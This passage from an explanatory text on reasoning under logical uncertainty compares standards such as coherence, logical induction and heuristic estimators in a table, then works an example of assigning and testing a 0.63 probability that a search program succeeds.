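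| Purpose | Standard | Main requirement or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check a few opinions for contradictions today | Coherence over a short list | Leaves the values open |
| Answer many random questions of one kind quickly | Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Needs a known distribution of questions |
| Make repeated decisions | BRIA | Needs a reward after each choice |
| Estimate one output from how the program works | Heuristic estimators | No satisfactory definition yet |
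| Test whether a scheme respects simple logical patterns in the limit | Inductive coherence | Ignores frequencies |
| Assign probabilities to all sentences as proofs arrive | Logical induction | Very slow, with no deadline for learning |

For *search*, only the informal argument gives a specific number, 0.63. A reasoner can use that number today and apply coherence over a short list to related claims, which gives "*search* outputs 0" a probability of 0.37. It can also test the argument on smaller problems, such as those with 20-bit strings and outputs, where a complete search takes only about a million tries. If the argument is sound, about 632 out of 1,000 different scrambling procedures of that size should produce all zeros for some string. A count of 400 would be a strong reason to doubt the 0.63 for *search*.
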